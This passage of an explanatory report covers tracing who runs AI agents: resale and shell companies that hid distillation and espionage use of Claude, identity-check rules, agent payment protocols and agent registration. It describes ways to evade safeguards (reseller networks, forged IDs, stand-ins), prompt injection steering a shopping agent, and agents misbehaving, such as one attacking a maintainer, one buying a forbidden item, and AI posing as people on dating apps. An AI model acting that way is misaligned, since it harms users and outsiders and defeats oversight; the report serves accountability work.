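Anthropic used payment details like these in the DeepSeek case, where the accounts shared payment methods, showed identical patterns and sent coordinated traffic. But it attributed the accounts to DeepSeek by using request metadata, the technical information that accompanies each request, to trace them to specific researchers there. In the Moonshot case, metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic relied on metadata and technical infrastructure, and compared the timing of the activity with the company's public product plans.

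The accused companies could also make it harder to group accounts by card. Alibaba's first pool of accounts used virtual cards, which are card numbers issued without a physical card, and a customer can often get a different number for each account. The issuer should still know who funds the cards, as the card company did when Michael Smith bought debit cards for his invented music listeners, but a model provider can't normally see the issuer's records.

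Even a correct match may identify only a reseller. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. If one card had paid for all of those accounts, an investigator who relied on the card alone could have mistaken three rival companies for a single operator, when they had probably used the same supplier.

Anthropic has an interest in accusing these companies, because they compete with it and it uses the accusations to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence because it is in Anthropic's private logs. OpenAI, which also competes with these companies, has given the accusations some support. According to Just Security, it told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions.

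When TechInformed published its report, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations or to journalists' questions about them. Their silence is not an admission, since each would gain little by discussing its customers or training data in public.

### Espionage by a hosted model

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a suspected Chinese state group, the one Chocron and colleagues mention, had used Claude to carry out much of its espionage campaign. Anthropic referred to the campaign again in September 2026, but still described the sponsor as suspected and cited no payment records. An account record can show which sessions belong together, but a spy agency is unlikely to pay in its own name.

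In the September report, Anthropic linked a group that used Claude against Ukrainian and European governments to Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian hacking group. The evidence included an operator who spoke Russian and used the alias "JackPoterz", methods and targets typical of Russian state espionage, and activity consistent with public reports about Midnight Blizzard. Much of this evidence probably came from the work the group gave Claude, which Anthropic could see regardless of the name on the account.

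AI is also making an attacker's skill a weaker clue to their identity. Investigators used to treat an unusually skilled operation as a sign of a government or a large criminal group. Anthropic warns that this sign is no longer reliable, because one person with a capable model can now run attacks that until recently required a skilled team.

### Why resale hides the user

Suppose the operator of the invented supplement agent buys access to a model from a small reseller, which buys it from a larger reseller, which pays the model provider. The provider's billing record names the larger reseller, the larger reseller's records name the smaller one, and the smaller reseller may be the only company that knows who the operator is. An investigator who starts with the provider needs three sets of records instead of one, possibly from three countries. If either reseller keeps no records or refuses to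 cooperate, the investigator can't trace the operator this way.

Checking the provider's direct customer more carefully wouldn't solve this problem, because a reseller could prove its own identity with genuine documents and still know nothing about the people who use its service.

One account in the September report belonged to a reseller, though it looked at first like that of a biology researcher applying for a grant. The reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Anyone who assumed the account holder had written all the messages would have blamed one person for what these customers did.

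A reseller may also hide who owns it. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax set up a shell company to sell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models without telling customers about its connection to MiniMax. The service offered no Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes that MiniMax created it to collect training data. Payments between MiniMax and the shell company could confirm who controlled the service, but a model provider has no power to demand their bank records.

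Resale can mislead investigators about the model as well as the user. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. If one of those customers had been running a harmful agent, an investigator would have gone to Moonshot and had no reason to ask Anthropic. If Anthropic had found the agent's text in its logs, it would have traced the text to an account belonging to Moonshot's supplier.

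But the forwarded requests sometimes contained information the billing records lacked. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi sent their own users' conversations to Claude, and some of these included names, email addresses or company data. One Moonshot customer submitted surveillance footage of a single person, and Anthropic judged from the material that the customer probably had ties to the Chinese military. The content of requests can therefore identify a user even when access has been resold several times. It can also expose innocent people who don't know that Anthropic has their data.

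Some resellers keep copies of their customers' conversations to sell to AI companies. Storm-2139's relay also recorded prompts. Such logs could last longer than the 30 days Microsoft keeps its own, and a court order or the seizure of a single server might reveal many users at once. Microsoft had found three more Storm-2139 users by the time it amended its complaint, although it doesn't explain how.

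### Closing accounts and closing resellers

A closed account is usually easy to replace. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude. The operator returned within days and was using new subscriptions under new identities within weeks. In this respect, model accounts are much more like the spammers' cheap domain names than their merchant accounts.

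Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 false accounts at the same time. Banning them one by one would have little effect if the network could create replacements faster than they were banned. Anthropic now tries to link suspicious accounts to an organisation before it acts, so it can close them together. It can also require identity checks when it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country.

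Acting against the supplier of false accounts may have a more lasting effect. Storm-1152, a group based in Vietnam, created about 750 million false Microsoft accounts and sold them to other criminals. Microsoft reports that seizing the group's infrastructure reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60 percent. It doesn't say what period it compared, so the effect may have faded later. Still, the seizure affected far more accounts than Microsoft could have closed individually.

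When a reseller hides an agent's spending, investigators may find it easier to trace the agent's income. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to pose as people on more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, more than 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people, who had to buy digital coins to keep talking once their allowance ran out. The studio mostly used Claude through Chinese resellers, so most of the accounts were little help in finding it.

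The studio still needed app stores to reach its customers. Anthropic gave Apple and Google the publisher identities under which the apps appeared. The stores pay publishers for sales, so the stores' records could lead to the studio's bank account. The apps could redirect customers to outside payment companies, which would reduce what the stores could see, but those companies would also have had to pay the studio.

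## Identity checks for cloud computing and AI access

Reseller networks could run thousands of false accounts at Anthropic because most customers can sign up without proving who they are. Banks, by contrast, must check their customers' identities under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. American officials have proposed a similar requirement for cloud companies, which rent out servers, storage and networks, but it has not become law. OpenAI and Anthropic have voluntarily begun checking some customers' identities.

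### From hackers' servers to AI models

The American proposal was originally aimed at hackers who rented American servers, attacked from them, and moved to new ones before investigators caught up. Some rented through foreign resellers, who might not know who their customers were. On 19 January 2021 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers.

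In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that cloud companies keep records on customers who use enough computing to develop the most advanced models, and report those who pose a high risk. The government would adjust the computing threshold over time so that the scheme covered only these developers. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) developed the argument in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which describes cloud companies as intermediaries that can secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and help enforce rules.

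President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, added two duties to the planned rules. Cloud companies would have to report foreigners who trained certain large AI models, and make their foreign resellers verify customers too.

### What the 2024 proposal would require

An agency of the Commerce Department published the draft on 29 January 2024. Suppose the operator of the invented supplement agent lives abroad and uses a company to rent an American server. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the cloud company would have to take these steps:

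1. Collect the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, and means and source of payment, as well as the network addresses used to reach the account.
2. Work out whether the customer is American. The company would have to verify only foreign customers and foreign owners.
3. Find the real owners behind a corporate customer, meaning anyone who holds at least 25 percent of it or exercises "substantial control" over it.
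4. Verify these people's identities, through documents or other sources, until it has a reasonable belief about who they are.
5. Decide what to do if verification fails, such as refusing the account, monitoring it more closely or closing it.
6. Keep the records for two years after the account closes or someone last uses it.

The control test matters because ownership is easy to divide. If five partners each hold 20 percent of a company, none reaches 25 percent, so the cloud company has to find out which partner runs the business. American banks have had to identify the owners of corporate customers since 2016, according to Mayer Brown (2024), a law firm. They also check customers against lists of terrorists and keep customers' identifying information for five years after an account closes.

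These checks would apply to every cloud account, however small, including free trials. Only the duty to report AI training would depend on a technical threshold. Biden's order set an initial threshold of 10^26 calculations for training a model and let the Commerce Department change it. Each report would identify the customer and the means of payment.

To find out whether the checks worked, the bureau also wanted cloud companies to report each year how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer and how they had resolved each case. If a company received evidence that a foreign reseller wasn't running proper checks, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. The Commerce Secretary could also restrict or ban accounts for particular foreigners, or for people in countries that were a frequent source of attacks. Companies that broke the rules would face civil or criminal penalties.

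For someone tracing an agent, the draft has two large gaps. It covers only services where customers can run software they choose, which probably excludes services that only let them send prompts to a hosted model. The rule would therefore be more likely to identify whoever rents an agent's server than whoever pays for its model. It also exempts Americans from verification. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, had rented a server, but the rule would have required the server company to verify their identity only if the company was American and the operator was foreign. A foreign fraudster could also pretend to be American, and the bureau asked for comments on whether the information in the first step would be enough to detect this.

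### Objections and the proposal's fate

The Commerce Department received 21 comments on an earlier outline in 2021. Many commenters supported keeping better records, but some expected skilled attackers to evade any identity check. Others warned that the threat of bans would drive foreign customers to cloud companies in other countries. Most commenters were concerned about the cost.

Business groups responded again in 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), whose members include both global cloud companies and businesses that depend on them, acknowledged the security concerns behind the draft. i2Coalition, which wrote *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), represented a different part of the industry, since most of its members are small or medium-sized companies such as web hosts.

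AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a public database of AI laws, lists the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on AI training. The duty to verify foreign customers is based on the 2021 order, which Trump signed, but the Commerce Department has since concentrated on chips.

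### Rules already in force

A chip rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also makes companies investigate their customers, but its purpose is export control. Chinese companies need a licence to obtain the most advanced American AI chips, but they could rent the same chips in data centers elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence if they know that a data center will use the chips to supply a significant amount of computing to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. Exporters and data centers must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners.

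The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An Nvidia H100 chip is rated at about 15,800 units, so the limit equals about 760 of them. Data centers that share their work over a network count as one. Data centers already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, which the bureau doesn't consider a comparable threat.

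A data center operator could comply with all of this without learning the name of anyone who runs an agent on its chips. It needs to know where a customer's parent company is headquartered and how much computing the customer uses. A January 2026 licensing rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security went further. It required buyers of certain advanced chips to run "rigorous" KYC checks to prevent unauthorised remote access, and applicants to list remote users with links to China, Russia, Iran or five other places.

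Since January 2023, China's regulations on "deep synthesis", which covers AI-generated text, images, audio and video, have required services to verify the real identities of individual users, for instance through a mobile phone number or identity card number. The closest equivalent in the European Union is the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, which requires domain name registrars to collect accurate contact details from their customers and to have procedures for verifying them. Those details could help trace the supplement websites, but not the model or server behind the agent.

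### The checks OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted

In April 2025, OpenAI introduced Verified Organisation, a check that gave developers who passed it access to the company's most advanced models, as Singh (2025) reported in *OpenAI introduces ID verification process for access to upcoming AI models*. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, some products now require proof of identity, some require proof of a business, and some require both. Individuals must photograph an original government identity document and may have to take a selfie. Businesses must provide their legal name and address, and may have to supply a registration or tax number and official documents.

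Each person can verify only one account or organisation. If every account had to pass this check, a network of 5,000 false accounts would need 5,000 people, or at least 5,000 convincing sets of documents. But customers who fail keep the access they already had. The check is therefore a greater obstacle to a company that wants to copy the newest model on a large scale than to a fraudster who needs one account and an older model.

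Da Costa reports in *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* that Anthropic began asking some consumers for identity documents and live selfies in April 2026. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that the company may check customers' identities when they use certain capabilities, or as part of its routine safety and compliance work. Someone verifying an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, along with their own identity document.

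Neither company's help page lists a business's owners among the details the company collects. The 2024 proposal would require a cloud company to look for those owners. Without that step, an employee or a hired director could pass the check in place of the person in charge.

The help pages also give no figures for how many customers fail, or how many of those were trying to hide something. Complaints on OpenAI's developer forum show that honest mistakes can cause a failure. A user called ryanlldridge submitted a screen capture instead of a photograph of the document, and then couldn't try again. Another developer wrote in *Requesting Staff Assistance* that a language mismatch had locked them out, and considered opening a new account to get around it. OpenAI warns that people who attempt several verifications may lose access altogether. Two complaints can't show how common such failures are,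 but someone with a false identity and time to prepare would probably know to avoid these mistakes.

### Whether the name belongs to the person in charge

The most thorough test of whether companies follow identity rules predates these AI checks. The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman described it in *Global Shell Games* (2014). They posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company and keep its ownership confidential, and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms around the world that form companies for clients. Standards from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental anti-money-laundering body, require such firms to identify a company's real owner.

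The researchers randomly varied the emails the firms received. Some of the invented customers seemed harmless, while others fitted the profile of a corrupt official's associate or someone financing terrorism. Some emails mentioned the international standards, and some included an offer to pay extra to avoid them.

In 48 percent of the replies, the firm didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent it asked for no identity documents at all. A dishonest customer can keep asking firms until one agrees to proceed without proper identification. If each reply independently had a 22 percent chance of requiring no documents, the chance of getting at least one such reply in ten would be about 92 percent (1 − 0.78^10).

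Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in wealthy countries such as the United States and Britain. Mentioning the standards didn't make firms more likely to comply. Firms were much less likely to ask for certified documents when the customer offered extra money.

The researchers didn't go on to buy the companies, so some firms might have demanded documents later. Governments have also tightened their rules since then. But the firms in the experiment often ignored obvious warning signs, even though they were supposed to check more suspicious customers more strictly. The cloud proposal would rely on the same kind of "risk-based" checks, designed by each company. Findley, Nielson and Sharman later requested bank accounts for companies with different levels of apparent risk, and reported in *Banking Bad?* that the banks were also largely insensitive to the difference.

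A reliable register of company owners would let cloud companies check a customer's answers. The United States began to build one in January 2024, when it started requiring most small companies to report their real owners to the Treasury. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. Only foreign companies registered to do business there still have to report, and they don't have to name American owners. A foreign fraudster can now avoid the register by forming a company in Delaware instead of registering one from abroad.

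Britain, by contrast, has since November 2025 required new company directors to verify their identity with the companies register or an authorised agent. This makes it harder to register an invented director, but a real person who lends their name for a fee can still pass the check.

Forged documents are also cheap. In August 2025 American and Dutch authorities took down VerifTools, an online marketplace that sold images of false driving licences and passports for as little as $9. US prosecutors said the FBI had bought counterfeit New Mexico licences there as a test and had linked about $6.4 million in illicit proceeds to the site. OpenAI and Anthropic reject screenshots and scans, which should stop someone who uploads such an image. A fraudster who prints the image onto a plastic card might get past this rule, and a live selfie helps only if the photograph on the card shows someone other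 than the fraudster.

A customer who passes an identity check with forged documents can still leave evidence. Their selfie, telephone number and payment card may help investigators trace them, and the provider can search for the same face or document number on other accounts. But investigators may trust a verified name too much, whereas they would know that the name on an unverified account could be false.

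### Costs to customers and small companies

Companies that check identities accumulate documents that criminals want. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained, through an outside customer service company, photographs of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted to prove their age. Anthropic leaves document images and selfies with a specialist company, Persona, and doesn't copy them to its own systems. That protects the images from a break-in at Anthropic, but customers then depend on Persona's security to protect pictures of their faces, which they can't change after a theft the way they can replace a card number within days.

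The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people lack official proof of identity. Others have documents that providers won't accept. OpenAI takes documents only from supported countries, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts temporary paper licences or digital ones on a phone. These restrictions make forgery harder, but they also exclude people who have done nothing wrong. Someone investigating a violent government may also have good reasons not to link a passport to their prompts.

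A legal duty to check customers' identities would cost small companies more per customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that an employee would need about 20 minutes to check each new foreign customer, at a cost of $39 including overheads. Writing the procedures would cost $9,440, and reviewing them would cost at least $4,872 a year. The annual review alone would add about $49 per customer for a web host with 100 new foreign customers a year, but less than $5 for one with 1,000.

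The total cost is very uncertain. Bureau of Industry and Security staff identified about 25 core cloud companies, but couldn't tell how many of 1,812 American telecommunications resellers also sold cloud services. The checks themselves would cost between about $78,000 and $71.5 million a year, depending on how many resellers did and how many customers each company had. Both figures assume that no company would have more than 1,000 new accounts to check in a year, which looks far too low for the largest companies.

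### Agents that fall below the thresholds

Most of these checks would never apply to the operator of a modest agent. The table shows how each would apply to a foreign operator running the supplement fraud.

| Check | What triggers it | Would it reach the operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud proposal: identity check | Any account with a foreign customer or owner | Yes, if they rent an American server, but the rule isn't in force |
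| Cloud proposal: AI report | A foreigner trains a very large model | No, the agent uses an existing model |
| Chip rule of November 2026 | Over about 760 H100 chips' worth of computing for companies based in China or other listed places | No |
| OpenAI's verification | Certain models, products and programs | Only if they want one of these |
| Anthropic's verification | Certain capabilities, safety and compliance checks | Only if they use one of these or Anthropic selects their account |

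Training a leading model takes far more computation than running an agent. An H100 chip can perform roughly 10^15 calculations a second, so one chip would have to run continuously for more than 3,000 years to reach the 10^26 calculations in Biden's order. Chocron and colleagues ran their experimental hacking agent on a single graphics card. Egan and Heim's scheme would not cover such an agent because they designed their threshold to exempt small users.

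Governments could require identity checks for every account, as the 2024 proposal would for foreigners. This would put a large number of ordinary customers through verification to find a few dangerous ones, who could still hire a stand-in or run an open model at home.

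## Card and bank payments made by agents

Most operators can pay for a model and a server themselves, but some agents now make purchases. A shopping agent can search several stores, fill a cart and pay with a card belonging to the person who gave it the task. The payment industry calls this person the "user" and the company that supplies the agent the "agent provider".

The bank that issued the card receives the amount, the seller's merchant account and a code for the type of goods, as in the test purchases from spam pharmacies. These details don't show whether the user asked for exactly those goods, set a lower price limit or wanted only a list of options. An investigator would need the agent provider's logs to find out.

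The lack of a specific instruction for each payment is also a legal problem. Most payment rules require each payment order to be traceable to an instruction from the account holder or someone legally entitled to act for them, according to the International Monetary Fund note *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026). A user who tells an agent to buy concert tickets when they go on sale has given a general instruction but has not seen the particular payment.

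### One purchase under Google's protocol

In September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which is meant to create evidence of what the user approved. It sets rules for the messages that agents, stores and payment companies exchange, while the money still moves through existing payment systems. According to the *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the initial version supports cards and similar methods, in which the seller collects the money. The developers plan to add real-time bank transfers.

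The documentation includes sample records for a pair of limited-edition gold trainers that cost $199. Suppose the user wants the agent to buy them as soon as they go on sale, even if the user is asleep:

1. The agent turns the request into two mandates, digital documents that set out what it may do. The checkout mandate lists acceptable shoes and stores. The payment mandate can limit the amount, the payee and the card.
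2. The user reads both on a screen that no language model controls and approves them, for instance with a fingerprint. A digital signature then makes any later change detectable. The sample checkout mandate expires after an hour.
3. The agent finds the shoes and fills a cart. The store signs a description of the cart, including the price.
4. The agent signs a final version of each mandate, which applies to this cart only.
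5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the company that holds the card details, such as a digital wallet. That company checks them, sometimes with the card network, and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The store checks that the cart is unchanged and meets the user's conditions. Its payment processor checks the payment mandates and takes the money.
7. The store and the processor each sign a receipt.

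A user who is present approves the finished cart and its price. In both cases, the two mandates contain the same hash, a short code computed from the store's signed cart, so nobody can later attach the payment approval to a different cart without changing the code.

AP2's core specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, lists who may be able to produce these records in a dispute. The table adds the user's original request, which the agent provider keeps.

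| Record | Who may be able to produce it | What it can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate and receipt | Agent, store | The goods and stores the user approved, and what the store sold |
| Payment mandate and receipt | Agent, wallet, card network, payment processor | The approved limits, the seller, the amount and the card |
| The user's original request | Agent provider, if it keeps its logs | What the user asked for |

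The payment mandate has fields for the seller, the amount and the card, but none for the user's name. An investigator who obtained a mandate would still have to ask the card issuer whose card it was.

### What the signatures leave open

The mandates give a store good evidence that it sold what someone had approved. They are weaker evidence of what the user wanted, because the agent drafts them. If the agent misunderstands the request, the mistake will be in the document that the user approves, and a user in a hurry may not notice it.

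The signature may come from the agent provider rather than the user. AP2 lets users sign with a digital credential from an outside issuer, but it also lets the provider sign with its own key after the user approves the terms on the provider's screen. If the provider signed and the user denies approving anything, the main evidence comes from a company with an interest in the outcome.

AP2's designers treat every agent as a potential attacker. They assume that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which text from a source such as a web page tricks an agent into following a stranger's instructions. Ordinary software must therefore check the mandates without relying on a language model. These checks limit the damage but can't rule it out. If a user lets an agent make 12 monthly purchases of household supplies, spending up to $30 each time, a tricked agent could waste $360 without breaking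 any of the user's conditions.

The specification also doesn't cover how long companies must keep the records or how anyone retrieves them. A user who questions a charge within days will probably find the store's copy, but a criminal investigation can take much longer. In the 3ve case, prosecutors relied on payments that were more than a year old when they announced the criminal charges.

### How Visa and Mastercard identify an agent

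AP2 limits what an agent can buy but leaves other systems to identify the agent. Visa and Mastercard have each developed a scheme for this.

In Visa's scheme, the agent attaches a digital signature to its request to the store. Under Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*, the store reconstructs the signed text and checks the signature with the agent's public key, a code that Visa can share freely. Only someone with the matching private key could have produced the signature. The store, or a company that runs part of its website, checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The agent also sends information about its purpose and whether the consumer already has an account with the store, and can include payment details. The first specifications applied only to Visa's own network.

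Mastercard's scheme, Agent Pay, also admits only verified agents. The company's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* describes "agentic tokens", which protect the card details and can limit individual transactions. The store also receives data it can use in a dispute, including the cart, the spending limit and how long the approval lasts.

Mastercard and Google have developed an additional record called Verifiable Intent. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, the record combines the consumer's verified identity, their instructions to the agent and the resulting transaction. The consumer must complete a biometric check before the agent can buy anything. This check can show that the right person unlocked a device, but it is still the card issuer that established the person's legal name.

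These schemes help stores distinguish approved shopping agents from unknown bots, but they may be less useful for identifying who set the task. If one company supplies the same agent to a million people, a valid signature could identify the company's agent without identifying the person using it.

### What companies have deployed

Davidovic and Tourpe described the use of agents in payments as early and limited in April 2026. Most services still focused on helping people find and compare products. Exceptions included Visa's and Mastercard's pilots, purchases inside ChatGPT and Google Search, and an Amazon feature that buys from other companies' websites.

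The systems for signed instructions were less advanced. AP2's sample programs imitate payment companies and move no real money. In March 2026, Mastercard still planned to add Verifiable Intent to Agent Pay "in the coming months", Fintech News Singapore reported. In April, the FIDO Alliance formed two working groups to write common standards, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026).

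AP2 is optional for stores and shopping platforms that use UCP, Google's wider commerce protocol. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* explains that the mandates apply only if both the store and the platform support them. Many purchases by agents therefore probably leave the same card records as any other online order.

### A shirt the agent was only supposed to find

In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not buy it. The agent orders a shirt anyway. The store records an order through the user's account, the agent provider records the instruction not to buy, and the payment service records the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the instruction.

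The records prove that someone or something used the account to buy a shirt, but not that this agent placed the order during this task. The user might have ordered the shirt personally, or changed their mind and told another agent to buy it. The store may know which company supplied the agent, but not which of that company's many agents it was.

The purchase could go through because the user had given the agent general access to the store account, perhaps weeks earlier. The store treats that access as permission to check out, and only the agent provider has the instruction not to buy. Luitel proposes giving each task a random reference that every company involved would record. The provider would sign the limits for that task, such as 15 minutes of searching and no purchases, and the store would check them before accepting an order.

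AP2 could also have stopped this purchase. The user had not approved a purchase mandate, so a store that required one would have refused the order. But a store that doesn't support mandates can send the agent to its ordinary checkout, where it can pay with a saved card. AP2 therefore protects the user only if the agent has no other way to pay.

A mandate could hurt the user. Suppose the agent had misread the request, drafted a mandate for one shirt under $30 and shown it to the user, who approved it without reading. The store would then hold signed evidence that the user authorised the purchase. The user's best evidence of the mistake would be the provider's log of the original request, which the store would never have seen.

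### Who bears the loss in the United States

AP2 doesn't determine who pays for a mistaken purchase. Under American law, that depends on whether the payment was authorised, and the main rules date from the 1970s.

The Truth in Lending Act, which covers credit cards, treats a charge as unauthorised if someone other than the cardholder made it without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder received no benefit. Authority is apparent when the cardholder's own conduct gives others good reason to believe in it. If an agent buys a shirt, the user can argue that they had forbidden the purchase, and can return the shirt so that they don't benefit. The card issuer can reply that the user connected the agent to an account with a saved card, so the store had good reason to accept the order.

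If the charge was unauthorised, the law limits the user's loss to $50, and the card networks' rules usually reduce it to zero. The store then usually loses the money, unless it used an extra identity check that shifts the loss to the card issuer. If the charge was authorised, the user has to pay. They can try to return the shirt or claim the money from the agent provider, but few people would sue over $30.

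Users who pay from a bank account may be in a weaker position. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, if an account holder gives someone a card, code or other means of access, that person's payments generally aren't unauthorised until the account holder tells the bank that the person may no longer make them. A bank could argue that saving a debit card with an agent has the same effect as giving the card to a person.

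Both laws refer to a "person", and it is unclear how that word applies when a company's software acts without a human decision. Davidovic and Tourpe add that it is hard to distinguish unauthorised use from a user's negligence under existing rules when an agent's error sends money to the wrong place.

A signed limit would make some of these disputes easier to settle. If a store received a mandate for $30 and accepted an order for $300, it could hardly claim to have believed the agent was allowed to spend that much.

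### Know your agent

A store that verifies an agent's signature may still not know who is legally responsible for the agent. Know-your-agent proposals would create a record of who is behind each agent and what it is allowed to do. Davidovic and Tourpe describe one version, in which regulators would require agents that make payments to have verifiable identities linked to legal entities. A bank, regulator or court would then have someone to question, fine or sue. Traceable identity is also a principle of the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety.

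The AI AGENT Act, which US Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026, would cover part of this. It would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions, and would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify or develop standards for proving that a user had delegated authority. Luitel objects that the bill wouldn't expressly require records that connect across companies, which are missing in the shirt dispute. NIST's draft plan, from February 2026, starts with agents inside organisations and postpones those from untrusted outsiders.

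*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel and colleagues, makes a more ambitious proposal. It uses "thin identity" for the link between an AI system's action and the human behind it. "Thick identity" separates one AI agent from another by its lasting goals, so that the law can influence the agent directly. Tracing an operator requires only thin identity, but this is still hard to establish because an agent can create many copies of itself, hire agents built on other companies' models and shut them all down within minutes.

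Their remedy is a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, run by AI systems and owned by identifiable humans. It could hold property, sign contracts and be a defendant in court. Every official action would need a digital signature from the A-corp's private key or from a more limited key derived from it. For example, one copy of an agent might have permission only to read network settings, while another could spend up to $100.

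A public registry would list each A-corp's owners and the public keys for checking its signatures. In an ordinary purchase, the store would see the A-corp's identity but wouldn't have to learn the owner's. Arbel and colleagues compare this to a card payment, in which the store checks the card and the issuer reveals the cardholder's identity only under legal process.

Owners would normally risk only what they had invested. If an owner put $5,000 into an A-corp and its agent caused $50,000 of damage, the victims might recover only a tenth of their loss. Courts could make the owner pay more if the owner had deliberately underfunded the company or used it to hide fraud, and an owner who ordered the wrongdoing would be personally liable. Arbel and colleagues accept limited liability partly because it would encourage people to register, and would reconsider it if it left too many victims unpaid.

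### Objections to registration

Fraudsters would have good reason not to register their agents under a voluntary system. Arbel and colleagues agree that such a system would fail, because some agents would present false credentials and some businesses would prefer not to check. They would therefore require registration for agents that take economically significant actions. Businesses and platforms would also have to verify an agent's credentials, and those that didn't could share liability for harm the agent caused.

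This rule would make it harder for an unregistered agent to buy from legitimate companies. But a business has to recognise an agent before it can ask for credentials, and an agent that uses its operator's browser and password may look like the operator. The operator of the invented supplement agent could avoid the rule more simply by buying the servers and phone numbers in person.

Registration would still help with operators who are careless but not criminal. The person behind MJ Rathbun, who described the agent as a social experiment, might have followed a registration rule, and might have supervised the agent more closely if their name had been on file.

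The registered owner could also be a shell company or a paid stand-in, since company registers often don't establish who controls a company. Arbel and colleagues would require A-corps to disclose their owners and would recognise a change of ownership only once it was on the public record. This would prevent an owner from secretly giving up ownership after an incident, but it wouldn't reveal whether the first owner was a stand-in. Even a false entry could help victims of the same agent discover that they had dealt with one A-corp, and a court could seize its assets while investigators questioned the stand-in.

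### What a harmed outsider gains

These payment systems mainly protect the people who take part in a purchase. Davidovic and Tourpe list 11 risks of agents in payments and who would bear each one. They name users, payment companies, central banks and regulators, but not people harmed by an agent they did no business with.

MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh, bought nothing from him, so AP2 would have given him no mandate or receipt. Even if the agent had used AP2 to rent its server, the hosting company would have held the record, and Shambaugh would probably have needed a subpoena to see it. AP2 also limits what each company receives, to protect the user's privacy, and only companies taking part in the task would see Luitel's task reference. These restrictions are reasonable for ordinary purchases, but they leave outsiders without the identifier they would need to request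 the right record.

Signed instructions could still help once a prosecutor or court was involved. Suppose the supplement agent had bought its own phone numbers through AP2. The carrier would already have a billing record that led to a card. The checkout mandate could also show that the operator had approved buying 500 numbers, which would make it difficult to claim that the agent had started a calling campaign unprompted. The mandate wouldn't show what the operator had told the agent to say on those calls.

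People who sent the supplement seller money by bank transfer would gain even less. They made the payments themselves, and American protection against unauthorised transfers generally doesn't cover payments made by the account holder, even if a lie led them to pay. The seller's agent wouldn't have needed a mandate, because it was receiving money, not spending it.

The A-corp proposal would help more of these victims because it also covers actions other than payments. Arbel and colleagues would make registration compulsory partly to protect strangers who can't choose which agent they deal with, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle. Under a broad version of their rule, GitHub would have had to check MJ Rathbun's credentials before letting it submit code. Shambaugh could then have sued the A-corp without first finding out who owned it.

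## Agents that pay with crypto wallets

When an agent pays by card, the bank that issued the card knows the cardholder's name. Some agents pay with crypto tokens instead, from wallets set up without a bank. Anyone can read the record of these payments, but it contains no names.

### Wallets and public ledgers

A crypto wallet is software that holds a private key, a very long random number. The software uses the key to calculate an address, which works like an account number, and only someone with the key can sign payments from that address. A program can create a wallet in a fraction of a second, without an internet connection. No company has to take part, so a wallet can be created without anyone checking the owner's identity.

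A blockchain is a ledger kept in identical copies on many computers. A public blockchain such as Base, which carries many agents' payments, shows the sender's address, the recipient's address, the amount and the time of each transfer. Investigators in the Methbot case needed legal process to read the bank records. By contrast, anyone, including a victim who knows the address, can look up a payment on a public blockchain, but finding the person behind the address takes other evidence.

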